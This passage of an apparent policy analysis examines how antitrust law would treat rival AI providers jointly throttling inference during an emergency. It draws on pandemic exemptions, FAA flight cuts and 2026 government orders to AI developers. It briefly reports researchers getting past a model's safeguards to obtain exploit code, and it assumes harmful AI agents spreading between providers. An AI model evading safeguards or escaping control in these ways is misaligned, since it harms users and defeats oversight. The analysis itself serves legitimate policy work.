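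The government doesn't appear to have granted any exemptions under this law. In their March 2020 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC mentioned the Act once, in a sentence about working with other agencies. The distributors' work on medicines was close to the Act's subject, but Delrahim cleared that work in a letter that did not discuss the Act. Companies that could get an answer in a week probably saw little point in a process that required government-run meetings and then up to five more weeks.

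Congress made the exemption temporary. A 2019 renewal ran to December 2023, and since then the exemption has depended on short extensions in other laws. Anyone wanting to use it in December 2026 would have to check whether the latest extension was still in force. Even if it was, the exemption wouldn't help AI providers, because reducing inference doesn't involve developing, making, distributing, buying or storing a medical product.

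### Comfort from Brussels

On 8 April 2020 the European Commission published a temporary framework for companies cooperating to relieve shortages. The Commission accepted that drug makers might need to exchange sensitive information or decide together which factory would make which medicine. Such cooperation wouldn't be an enforcement priority if it was necessary to increase output, temporary, and no broader than the shortage required. Companies had to keep records and show them to the Commission on request.

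The same day, the Commission sent a *comfort letter* to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, assuring the companies that they could coordinate production of critical hospital medicines under certain safeguards. Like an American review letter, it didn't bind courts, so it couldn't stop customers from suing. The Commission also didn't promise to respond within seven days under its framework, which it withdrew in October 2022.

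Joint throttling would not have met the framework's condition on output. European farm law, by contrast, lets the Commission suspend the ban on anticompetitive agreements for up to six months when a market is badly out of balance. The Commission did so at the end of April 2020, after restaurants and flower shops had closed. Milk producers could then plan their output together, and potato and flower growers could jointly withdraw products from the market.

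These measures had much more legal force than a comfort letter because they suspended the ban itself. Their stated purpose was to let producers reduce a surplus. No equivalent power exists for AI services.

### The British grocery order

British ministers have a more general power under the Competition Act 1998. The responsible minister can exclude a type of agreement from the ban on cartels for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", and can backdate the exclusion so that the law treats the ban as never having applied.

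The government announced on 19 March 2020 that it would relax the law for supermarkets, whose customers were emptying the shelves. The minister made the order on 27 March, and it covered agreements from 1 March onwards. Supermarkets could share information about stock, lend one another staff and delivery vans, and coordinate opening hours and limits on how much of a product each shopper could buy. They could not share information about costs or prices, and they had to notify the minister of their agreements.

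The limits on shoppers look a little like throttling, because rivals agreed to refuse sales that customers wanted. But the limits were meant to spread the available food among more people, and total sales didn't have to fall. A dairy industry order that spring went further by letting competitors cooperate to reduce production temporarily, at a time when cafés had closed and farms had more milk than anyone could process.

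An exclusion order protects companies from both private claims and action by the competition authority, at least under the British ban on anticompetitive agreements. Its main weakness is that there is no independent check beforehand. One minister decides what counts as exceptional and compelling, and companies can start before anyone has examined their agreement. An order for AI should have a short expiry date, ban discussion of prices, and require providers to notify the government within hours.

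### Could any of these start in an afternoon?

| Route | Speed | Who could still sue | Could it cover a joint 60% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business review letter | 5 to 8 days in the pandemic, usually months | The Justice Department if it changed its mind, states, customers | Perhaps, if a federal agency set and supervised the cap |
| US medical countermeasures exemption | 15 to 25 working days, after official meetings | Nobody under antitrust law, if companies kept to the agreement | No |
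| EU comfort letter | No deadline | Customers and national authorities | Not under the 2020 framework |
| UK exclusion order | 8 days from announcement to order | Nobody under the British ban on such agreements | Yes, if the order listed it |

None of the procedures was fast enough to approve a new plan for a cut that had to begin the same afternoon. Even a letter issued in five days would arrive two days after a 72-hour cut had ended. Providers could ask for a letter in advance, which would give the department time to question the triggers and the percentages.

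The British order is the most useful of the four in a sudden emergency because it can be backdated. Providers could cut capacity immediately and get legal cover the following week. Until then, they would be relying on a minister's promise, and a minister who disliked the result could decline to sign the order.

Britain's fuel industry offers a better model. In September 2021, when drivers were queuing for petrol, the government activated an exemption it had prepared years earlier so that suppliers could share information and send fuel where it was scarcest. A standing exclusion for AI emergencies could work the same way, with the permitted cuts written down in advance and one named official able to activate it. But it would protect providers only under British law, so a worldwide cut would need separate legal protection in the United States and the European Union.

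## Flight cuts ordered or brokered by the US aviation regulator

A British exclusion order allows rivals to agree on a cut but doesn't require them to make one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can order competing airlines to fly less, as it did at 40 airports during the government shutdown of November 2025. It can also call the airlines to a meeting and collect their offers to cut flights, under rules that stop them from bargaining with one another. Either way, rivals reduce what they sell at the same time, by stated amounts, for safety or to relieve congestion, which closely resembles graded throttling.

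### Offers to the regulator instead of to rivals

Congress created these meetings in December 2003. The U.S. Code's *Delay reduction actions* lets the Secretary of Transportation ask airlines to meet with the head of the FAA, the Administrator, to discuss flight cuts at a severely congested airport. The Administrator must first decide that a meeting is necessary, and the Secretary must find that it would meet a serious transportation need or achieve an important public benefit. The Administrator chairs the meeting, which is open to every scheduled airline, and announces targets for the cuts at least 48 hours beforehand. An airline must make any offer to the Administrator "rather than to another carrier". The public gets a transcript within three business days.

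A 2012 law, which the U.S. Code reproduces in a note, made it compulsory for the Administrator to call the airlines together if flights exceed an airport's maximum hourly rate and the excess is likely to seriously affect the safe and efficient use of the airspace. If the airlines can't agree on a large enough cut, the Administrator must take whatever action is necessary to bring it about.

None of this exempts the airlines from antitrust law. Instead, the FAA clears its procedure with the Justice Department. Before a meeting about Chicago's O'Hare airport in March 2026, the two agencies exchanged letters, which appear in the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026). They agreed on these steps:

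1. The FAA warns the airlines that antitrust law applies, and forbids them to discuss flight cuts, prices or markets in front of one another.
2. It hands out a list of total flights in each half-hour, without naming airlines, and says how far the busiest periods need to come down.
3. Each airline meets officials alone and offers specific cuts. Justice Department lawyers can attend, and the FAA transcribes the session.
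4. The FAA adds up the offers, gives everyone the new totals, and repeats the private sessions if necessary. It can also give an airline a confidential target of its own.
5. The Administrator issues a final order.

An airline can make its offer conditional on the FAA achieving a stated overall reduction, but not on what a particular rival does. The same kind of condition would help an AI provider that is afraid to throttle alone. In the 72-hour example, the provider could tell an official that it would go down to 60% if total inference fell to 65% or less. It would then avoid most of the disadvantage of acting alone without learning what any rival had promised.

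The Justice Department replied that it was "not presently inclined" to act against airlines that followed the procedure. Like a business review letter, this reply doesn't prevent customers or states from suing. But their case would be weak, because an airline that makes its offer privately and then obeys an order hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor.

### O'Hare in 2004 and Newark in 2025

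The FAA first tried a smaller deal at O'Hare. In January 2004, American and United, which together had about 88% of the airport's scheduled flights, agreed to cut their planned peak-hour schedules by 5%. When delays continued, they agreed to cut another 2.5%, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2005). But PBS's *Chicago's O'Hare Airport Major U.S. Airlines Agree to Reduce Flights* reported that new discount airlines quickly replaced the cut flights with their own. The FAA (2004) found that the August schedule still had about 170 more flights a day than a year earlier.

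That August, the FAA called in all the airlines. After two weeks of negotiations, they accepted a limit of 88 scheduled arrivals an hour at O'Hare, except for 98 in the hour from 8 p.m. (FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O’Hare International Airport*). About 120 flights an hour had been arriving before (AviationPros' *FAA Extends Caps on O'Hare's Arrivals*), so the limit of 88 was a cut of about 27%. Business Travel News' *Feds, Airlines Reach O'Hare Pact* reported that United gave up 20 arrivals between noon and 8 p.m. and American gave up 17.

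The limits started in November. Within a month, average arrival delays were more than 40% lower than a year earlier, the Transportation Secretary said in MHL News' *DOT Seeks to Extend O'Hare Flight Limits*. The FAA kept extending the limits until October 2008, when a new runway was due to open.

Newark's problems came on more suddenly, in the spring of 2025. Construction had closed a runway, equipment kept failing, and the team guiding the airport's traffic had only 24 of the 38 fully trained controllers it needed. FAA officials met seven airlines separately between 14 and 16 May, with Justice Department lawyers monitoring. On 20 May the agency set temporary limits of 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during construction, and 34 of each at other times. These were cuts of 27% and 12% from the normal limit of 77 total flights an hour. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty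 International Airport* (2025) confirmed the limits in June, with a final expiry date of 31 December. In September the FAA (2025) extended them to October 2026 and raised the higher limit from 68 total flights an hour to 72.

The FAA limited flights at Newark six days after the first meeting, which is fast for a regulator but twice the length of the 72-hour cut in AI capacity. Temporary limits at both airports lasted much longer than the FAA first planned. An order to throttle AI capacity would therefore need an expiry date that officials couldn't extend without new evidence.

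### Whose flights to cut

O'Hare became overcrowded again in 2026, when American and United were competing to expand there. Airlines had published summer schedules with more than 3,080 flights on peak days, up from about 2,680 the summer before, while construction was still slowing traffic on the ground. The FAA proposed a limit of 2,800 flights a day at a meeting on 4 March, which ended without agreement, and 2,608 at a second round of meetings. In April it imposed a limit of 2,708, 12% below the published peak, with between 30 and 84 flights in each half-hour.

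The limits were due to start on 17 May, but the FAA (2026) moved the date to 2 June because airlines had already assigned crews. In July the FAA extended the limits to 30 October 2027.

The airlines disagreed most about the baseline, the schedule from which the FAA would calculate each airline's share. The agency chose the approved schedules for summer 2025. United, which had planned the largest expansion, called this arbitrary and suggested several alternatives, including the schedules the FAA had approved for 2026. The FAA answered that if it based cuts on planned flights, airlines would publish unrealistic schedules to improve their bargaining position. Spirit, a discount airline that had already cut its O'Hare flights by about half since 2024, wanted the cuts to fall on the two biggest airlines.

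The choice of baseline could matter even more in AI, where companies can grow very quickly. Suppose one provider's output has stayed at 100 units over the past year while another's has grown from 50 to 100, and an order cuts their combined output from 200 to 120. If the regulator divides the 120 units in proportion to current output, each provider gets 60. If it uses last year's output, the first gets 80 and the second gets 40, which are cuts of 20% and 60% from their current output. Average output over the week before the emergency would probably be the fairest baseline, because it is recent and nobody could have inflated it in anticipation of the cut.

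Even a proportional cut can favour incumbents, because it preserves market shares. United had 65% to 70% of flights at Newark, and the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, warned the FAA against cuts there that would hurt low-fare competitors. Spirit asked the FAA to limit each airline to half of the peak-hour flights, but the FAA said this would require new regulations. The FAA also refused to publish each airline's cuts because the airlines had asked for confidentiality, so outsiders could not easily check whether the burden was fair.

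After the 2004 agreement at O'Hare, the government made an exception for smaller competitors. New airlines, and those with fewer than eight arrivals, could apply to add a flight between 9 a.m. and noon. A similar exception for small AI providers would have to end if the agents moved to those providers.

American and United both praised the 2026 extension (Shepardson 2026, *FAA extends flight cuts at Chicago O’Hare for another year*). They may simply have wanted fewer delays, but the limits also spared them an expensive race to add flights. When an industry's largest companies welcome a limit on output, the regulator has good reason to check whether the limit is still necessary.

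### The shutdown order of November 2025

Air traffic controllers had been working without pay since 3 October 2025 because Congress hadn't agreed on a budget. On 6 November the FAA (2025) announced flight cuts, and the first took effect the next morning. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) scheduled the cuts to reach 10% within a week, but the required cut never rose above 6%.

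| From 6 a.m. on | Planned cut | Cut actually required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

Controllers' unpaid work ended on 12 November, and staffing was returning to normal. That day, the FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) held the cut at 6% and let the agency change the percentage through a short notice on its website. The FAA used this power two days later, in its *November 14 Addendum* (2025), to lower the cut to 3%. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) ended the cuts ten days after they had begun.

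These percentages were legal minimums. On 14 November the FAA said it had found airlines whose cuts were too small, but it didn't name them or give figures. A large airline could be fined up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit, and the agency kept the right to punish past violations after the order ended.

### How the airlines shared the cut

Every airline had to cut the same percentage of its scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at each of the 40 airports. Airlines chose which flights to cancel and sent the FAA a list each day. The agency could reject a list that hurt regional routes too much or left some hours crowded.

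The FAA calculated the cut by airline brand, but many brands sell flights that a regional partner operates under the partner's own certificate. Suppose a brand has 100 daily flights at an airport, and a partner operates 40 of them. The brand could have made a 10% cut by cancelling ten of the partner's 40 flights, or a quarter of them, and none of its own. The FAA prevented this by limiting the cut under any one certificate to 15%. The partner could then lose only six flights, so the other four had to come from the brand's other flights. A throttling order could also let providers choose whom to cut off, but limit how much of the cut fell on one group, such as small businesses.

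The agency also protected airlines from losing their *slots*, which are permissions to take off or land at a particular time. At the most crowded airports, an airline that doesn't use a slot often enough can lose it to a competitor. The FAA promised to treat cancelled flights as if the airlines had flown them. *US FAA extends slot relief at New York airports* (Corry, 2026) reports that the agency has given airlines similar relief around New York during a long shortage of controllers. A regulator could not protect an AI provider in the same way, because it could not promise that the provider's customers would come back.

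Federal law entitles passengers to a refund when an airline cancels their flight and they choose not to travel, even if the government ordered the cancellation. Airlines generally didn't have to pay for hotels or meals, because they hadn't caused the cancellations. A throttling order would have to create a similar rule for AI subscribers, such as the $0.80 credit in the earlier example.

The order let the airlines talk to one another, which was its most unusual feature for antitrust law. The FAA expected them to "work cooperatively" to spread cancellations through the day, and said it might choose the flights itself if they couldn't. The Justice Department again said it was not presently inclined to sue. It reasoned that the cuts were temporary, the cooperation was limited, the safety need was urgent, and the airlines' antitrust lawyers would be present. The assurance didn't cover discussions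 of prices, or of schedules beyond the ordered cuts.

Providers could use a similar arrangement to keep hospitals online during a cut. An agency would set the 60% limit, and the providers would discuss only how to share urgent work, with their lawyers on the call. The O'Hare procedure is legally safer because it keeps rivals apart, but officials would have to do all the coordinating.

### Doubts about the safety data

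The FAA justified the order with voluntary safety reports from October and "evidence of increased stress" in its data. The order included no figures showing how much the risk had grown or why 10% was the right cut. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, asked the FAA to give Congress the risk assessment behind the decision. Some critics suspected that the administration was using cancelled flights to pressure Democrats during the budget dispute.

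The FAA later said its data showed a correlation between controller staffing and stress on the system. It reduced the cuts as staffing improved, as a regulator concerned about safety would. When it ended the order, the FAA (2025) said its safety team had recommended the decision. But staffing improved just as the shutdown ended, so the timing fits a political motive equally well. Tired, unpaid controllers are a plausible danger, and the agency could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing its data.

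An AI regulator would face the same suspicion and would probably have less data. Even if it had to keep some evidence secret at first, it could publish its reasons for each percentage after the emergency.

### What an AI emergency would lack

The FAA's authority is unusually strong. It certifies airlines, and Congress has given it broad power to assign the use of airspace and issue emergency orders. It also runs air traffic control, so it can keep planes on the ground. In November 2026 it stopped departures nationwide for about five hours after a network update crashed, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). AI providers don't need a comparable federal licence to operate, and no agency runs the data centres that serve their customers. The government's powers over AI developers, such as export controls, were mostly written for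 other purposes.

Flights are also easy to count, like the barrels in a state's oil quota. Airlines publish their schedules months ahead, and anyone can see whether a plane took off. Inference has no obvious unit. Suppose a provider handles 990 short chats that use one unit of computing power each, and 10 long agent runs that use 99 units each. If it refuses 400 chats, it cuts requests by 40% but computing power by only about 20%, without stopping any agent runs. An order would have to limit computing power or agent runs, and the regulator would need access to the providers' records to check compliance.

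The FAA also knows from years of observation roughly how many planes a runway can handle. Nobody has a similar figure for how much inference is safe while harmful agents are spreading. A regulator would have to adjust the cut in steps, as the FAA did during the shutdown, but over hours instead of days.

Foreign competitors would also be harder to control in AI than in aviation. The law on delay-reduction meetings applies only to American airlines, but a foreign airline still needs American permission to land at O'Hare. An AI agent could switch to a foreign provider or a downloaded model and keep working without any American agency's permission.

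AI providers can reduce service within minutes because they have no crews or aircraft to reposition, whereas the FAA gave airlines up to a week's notice of later cancellations during the shutdown. An agency could prepare for such cuts now by agreeing on a procedure with the Justice Department and naming officials to hear each provider's offer separately. But without a law like the one from 2012, it couldn't impose the rest of the cut if the offers fell short.

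## Government orders to AI developers in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the US government was influencing when companies could release their most advanced AI models, although no statute plainly gave it that power. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called this a de facto licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

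The government used both binding orders and requests that a company would be unwise to refuse. The difference would matter if rivals cut service together, because an order protects them from antitrust claims in a way that a request doesn't.

### Why obeying an order isn't a conspiracy

A binding order takes the decision away from the company. If an agency separately told four providers to cut inference to 60%, each would have the same obvious reason to comply, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that they had agreed with one another. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about the Berkeley landlords who obeyed a rent ceiling.

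The protection covers only what the order requires. During the Second World War, the Canadian government made a subsidiary of Union Carbide its sole agent for buying and allocating vanadium, a metal used in steel. A rival said the subsidiary had used this position to shut the rival out of the Canadian market as part of a conspiracy. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court let the claim proceed because nothing indicated that Canadian law had compelled the subsidiary to discriminate.

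If the government ordered each AI provider to cut capacity to 60%, the providers might also agree not to sign up one another's customers, or to wait for one another before restoring service. The order wouldn't protect either agreement from antitrust liability. A request with no legal force wouldn't protect even the cut itself, as the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* found.

If a court later strikes down an order, a provider that obeyed it is in a fairly good position, because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware excused oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner on Venezuela's orders, and declined to consider whether the orders were valid under Venezuelan law. An American court would have less reason to defer to an unlawful order from its own government. Providers that learned their order was void but agreed to continue the capacity cut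 would lose their protection from then on.

The Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of American sales law, can also excuse a seller that failed to perform a contract because it obeyed a government order in good faith, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". That rule covers goods, but courts apply a similar one to services. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act separately protects companies that comply with orders under that Act.

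### Implied immunity and *Credit Suisse*

Sometimes a regulatory system displaces antitrust law even though Congress never said so. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors sued ten investment banks that had sold shares in newly listed technology companies. They said the banks had jointly forced buyers to accept extra conditions, such as promising to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court threw out the antitrust suit because it was clearly incompatible with securities law. The Court considered whether:

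- securities law gave a regulator authority to supervise the conduct;
- the regulator actually used that authority;
- applying both bodies of law risked conflicting requirements;
- the conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

The banks won even though the Court assumed that securities regulators had forbidden the conduct and would continue to do so. Banks have to cooperate to sell new shares, and only a fine line separates lawful from unlawful cooperation. The Court feared that antitrust juries around the country would draw that line in different places and scare banks away from useful work.

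AI providers couldn't make this argument today. No federal regulator has authority over how much inference they sell, so they would fail the first condition. A provider can also easily obey an export order without making an agreement with a rival.

If Congress gave an agency the power to set and supervise joint limits on inference, a court might find that AI providers acting under that authority were immune from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even fixed brokerage commissions were immune, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to review them and had long used it. Congress can also rule out immunity with a clause that preserves antitrust law, as it did for telephone companies in 1996. A bill on AI emergencies should therefore address antitrust law explicitly.

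### Eighteen days without Fable

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order ruled out using this part of it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

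Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic by other means. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

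At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

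In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company later tested eight other models, including several much weaker ones, and all could write the same exploit.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

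The letter was clearly an order, since Lutnick backed it with a threat of criminal charges, as reported in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Its legality is less clear. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to require licences where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a worldwide restriction on these grounds had no precedent.

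It's also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. A user abroad sees the answer but not the model's code or its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

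In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped a required interagency review and public notice. The head of the export control bureau later said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global reported. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the point.

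### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". The administration agreed to a broad release by 8 July, after government testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

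OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 appeared.

The government pressure on AI companies is probably real, but it wouldn't help them much in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948) that going along with an illegal scheme violates the Sherman Act as much as creating one. Companies that gave in to government pressure would still need to show that the law required their conduct.

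### If several rivals had complied together

| Event | Order or request | Antitrust exposure if several rivals had complied together |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the 2 June executive order | Request | Low if each company deals with the government alone; high if they agree to delay their releases |
| 12 June letter to Anthropic | Order, for foreign nationals | Very low for blocking foreign nationals; higher if they agree to cut off Americans too |
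| 26 June list of approved Mythos users | Order with exceptions | Low if each serves everyone it is allowed to; higher if they divide the list among themselves |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Request | Low if each decides alone; high if they agree on the limits |

If three companies had received the 12 June letter, and foreign nationals accounted for 60% of each one's traffic, the order would have compelled each company to cut only that 60%. Each could still have lawfully cut off all its traffic if it decided for itself that it couldn't separate the other 40%. But if one company could have checked its business customers' nationality within the hour and promised the others not to, the order wouldn't have protected that promise.

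As part of its return to service, Anthropic is working with its rivals Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score *jailbreaks*, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The score would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A shared scale carries little antitrust risk. But the framework will also cover how developers should respond, and if the companies agreed to withdraw any model with a top-scoring jailbreak, they would be agreeing to limit output without any order requiring it.

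### Could Washington order a cut at home?

Export controls affected Americans in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If providers build reliable nationality checks, a letter like June's would not interrupt domestic service. The Commerce Department could try making export licences conditional on a provider throttling service everywhere, including in the United States, but a judge might question how limiting domestic customers relates to exports.

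The other laws provide no better basis for ordering a cut in AI capacity. The emergency sanctions law requires a foreign threat and generally exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. It is doubtful that the Defense Production Act's power to allocate resources covers a simple cut in capacity. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but an accidental escape by AI agents wouldn't meet that condition, and a data centre running AI models may not count as such a facility.

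The president also cannot rely on the emergency alone for legal authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute authorized it.

No existing federal power clearly allows the government to order several providers to cut domestic inference. The government might issue such an order anyway, and providers would probably comply before contesting it, as Anthropic did. They would be reasonably safe from antitrust liability if each received its own written order with a penalty for noncompliance. But a provider that refused might well win in court, and the other three could not safely agree to continue the cuts without it.

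### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has a clearer power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a provider that refuses. Such a request is much closer to an order than the one OpenAI received.

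The Commission may hold talks with the provider first but doesn't have to, so in principle it could act quickly. But it would deal with one company and one model at a time, and the Act mainly covers whether a model is available at all. A request to reduce a model's service by 40% might count as a restriction, but nobody has tested this.

Providers that each complied with such a request would have a good defense to a cartel claim, because they could point to the kind of legal compulsion that the Italian match case requires. The Commission can also accept a provider's own commitments and make them binding. But if four providers had privately agreed on 60% before offering it, the binding decisions probably wouldn't excuse that agreement.

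### Proposals for an American power

Anthropic published a legislative proposal in June 2026, which Amodei summarized in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposal, patterned on the FAA, would require outside experts to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for those four reasons and with safeguards against political favouritism. This power would help with a single dangerous model, but it wouldn't obviously allow officials to cut AI capacity across every provider when they don't yet know which model is responsible.

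Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models costing more than $100 million to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, and regulators would consider also requiring graduated measures, including "throttling" the inference rate. After a serious incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order the company involved to take proportionate action.

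The bill has three gaps as a basis for joint emergency limits. The secretary could act only after an incident. The order would go to "the covered entity at issue", which may not include a provider that the agents haven't reached yet. And the bill doesn't mention antitrust law, so providers that coordinated their response would have to rely on a court finding an implied immunity.

The fine for disobeying an order, up to $20 million a day, may also be too small to make providers comply. A provider with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If its revenue fell in proportion to its service, a 40% cut in service would cost it about $55 million a day, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The government could also go to court to enforce the order, but that takes time.

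### The danger of favouritism

The June order also shows how a power to halt one company's models can help its competitors. Shutting down one of the four providers completely would, on the demand curve from the 72-hour example, reduce total output from 80 to 60 and raise the price from 20 to 40. Each rival would still sell 20 units, but its revenue would double from 400 to 800. A company could therefore profit from persuading officials that a rival's model was dangerous, and *Noerr-Pennington* would usually protect the attempt from antitrust liability. Amazon's motives in June are unclear, because it sells its own models but also resells Anthropic's.

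Officials may also favour some companies over others. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that this dispute was the reason for the order. Nobody has shown this, but the letter's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dismiss. Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family has invested in. The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now shut down an American lab whenever someone finds a flaw, given that all software has flaws.

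An order that applied the same percentage to every provider would leave less room for favouritism, though officials would still choose the baseline. Conner wants any power to restrict models to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Court review would often come too late for a brief cut in capacity. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would then have five days to answer while the order stayed in force. A 72-hour cut could be over before the company got a reply. Congress could make each order lapse after a day or two unless a judge extended it, so officials would have to show their evidence while it could still make a difference.

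Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticizes the government's reliance on blunt tools such as emergency export controls and private pressure. In June, officials worried about one technique for finding software flaws ended up taking Fable away from all its users. If they had had the legal power to order smaller and shorter cuts, they could have started with a less drastic step.

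## Proposed safe harbours for AI safety agreements

If officials can't order AI providers to cut capacity, the antitrust agencies or Congress could reduce the antitrust risk to providers of agreeing on a cut. Four kinds of *safe harbour* were under discussion in 2026, from weakest to strongest: new agency guidance, review letters for particular plans, a wider version of an existing research statute, and a new statutory exemption. Most of their supporters wanted to protect shared warnings and joint safety tests. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would go further and protect some agreements to limit AI services.

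### Conversations the labs avoid

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that fear of antitrust law blocks useful work. A researcher who finds a danger that may affect a rival's model needs to contact that rival quickly. The company's lawyers can't give blanket approval for such contacts, because the legal risk depends on the facts of each one. A busy researcher may not bother to ask. Startups have even less time for legal reviews.

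The article's main example is *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust law had made the group's members cautious even about discussing how to spot Chinese distillation, and that they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

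Countering distillation might require companies to limit output jointly. A company can slow distillation by releasing a new model only to trusted customers, but if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, Chinese labs can copy that one instead. Harmful agents create the same problem if they can move to whichever provider is still at full capacity.

Meserole's testimony is good evidence that the fear of antitrust liability is real, because he identified a specific conversation that hadn't taken place. But companies have an interest in blaming the law, and Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep them from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, though Felstead points out that they used only models already on the market, perhaps to avoid scrutiny. The fear is probably excessive when companies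 want to share warnings, but well founded when they want to cut service jointly.

### New guidelines and review letters

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2026 they asked the public what should replace them (docket ATR-2026-0001). Just Security lists several submissions that asked for guidance on AI security, including those from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

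The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wanted the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they stay reasonably limited to activities such as research, testing and validation. That would reduce the legal risk of joint safety tests, but it wouldn't cover an agreement to serve customers less.

The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article, after the Schiff–Banks bill appeared in late July. In November, antitrust experts were still discussing guidance the agencies should provide. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have replaced the old guidelines.

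The agencies solved a similar problem in 2014 by announcing that antitrust law shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They could issue a comparable statement on AI, telling company lawyers that engineers may exchange technical details that identify harmful agents. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was noncommittal in April 2026. He wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" but also warned companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

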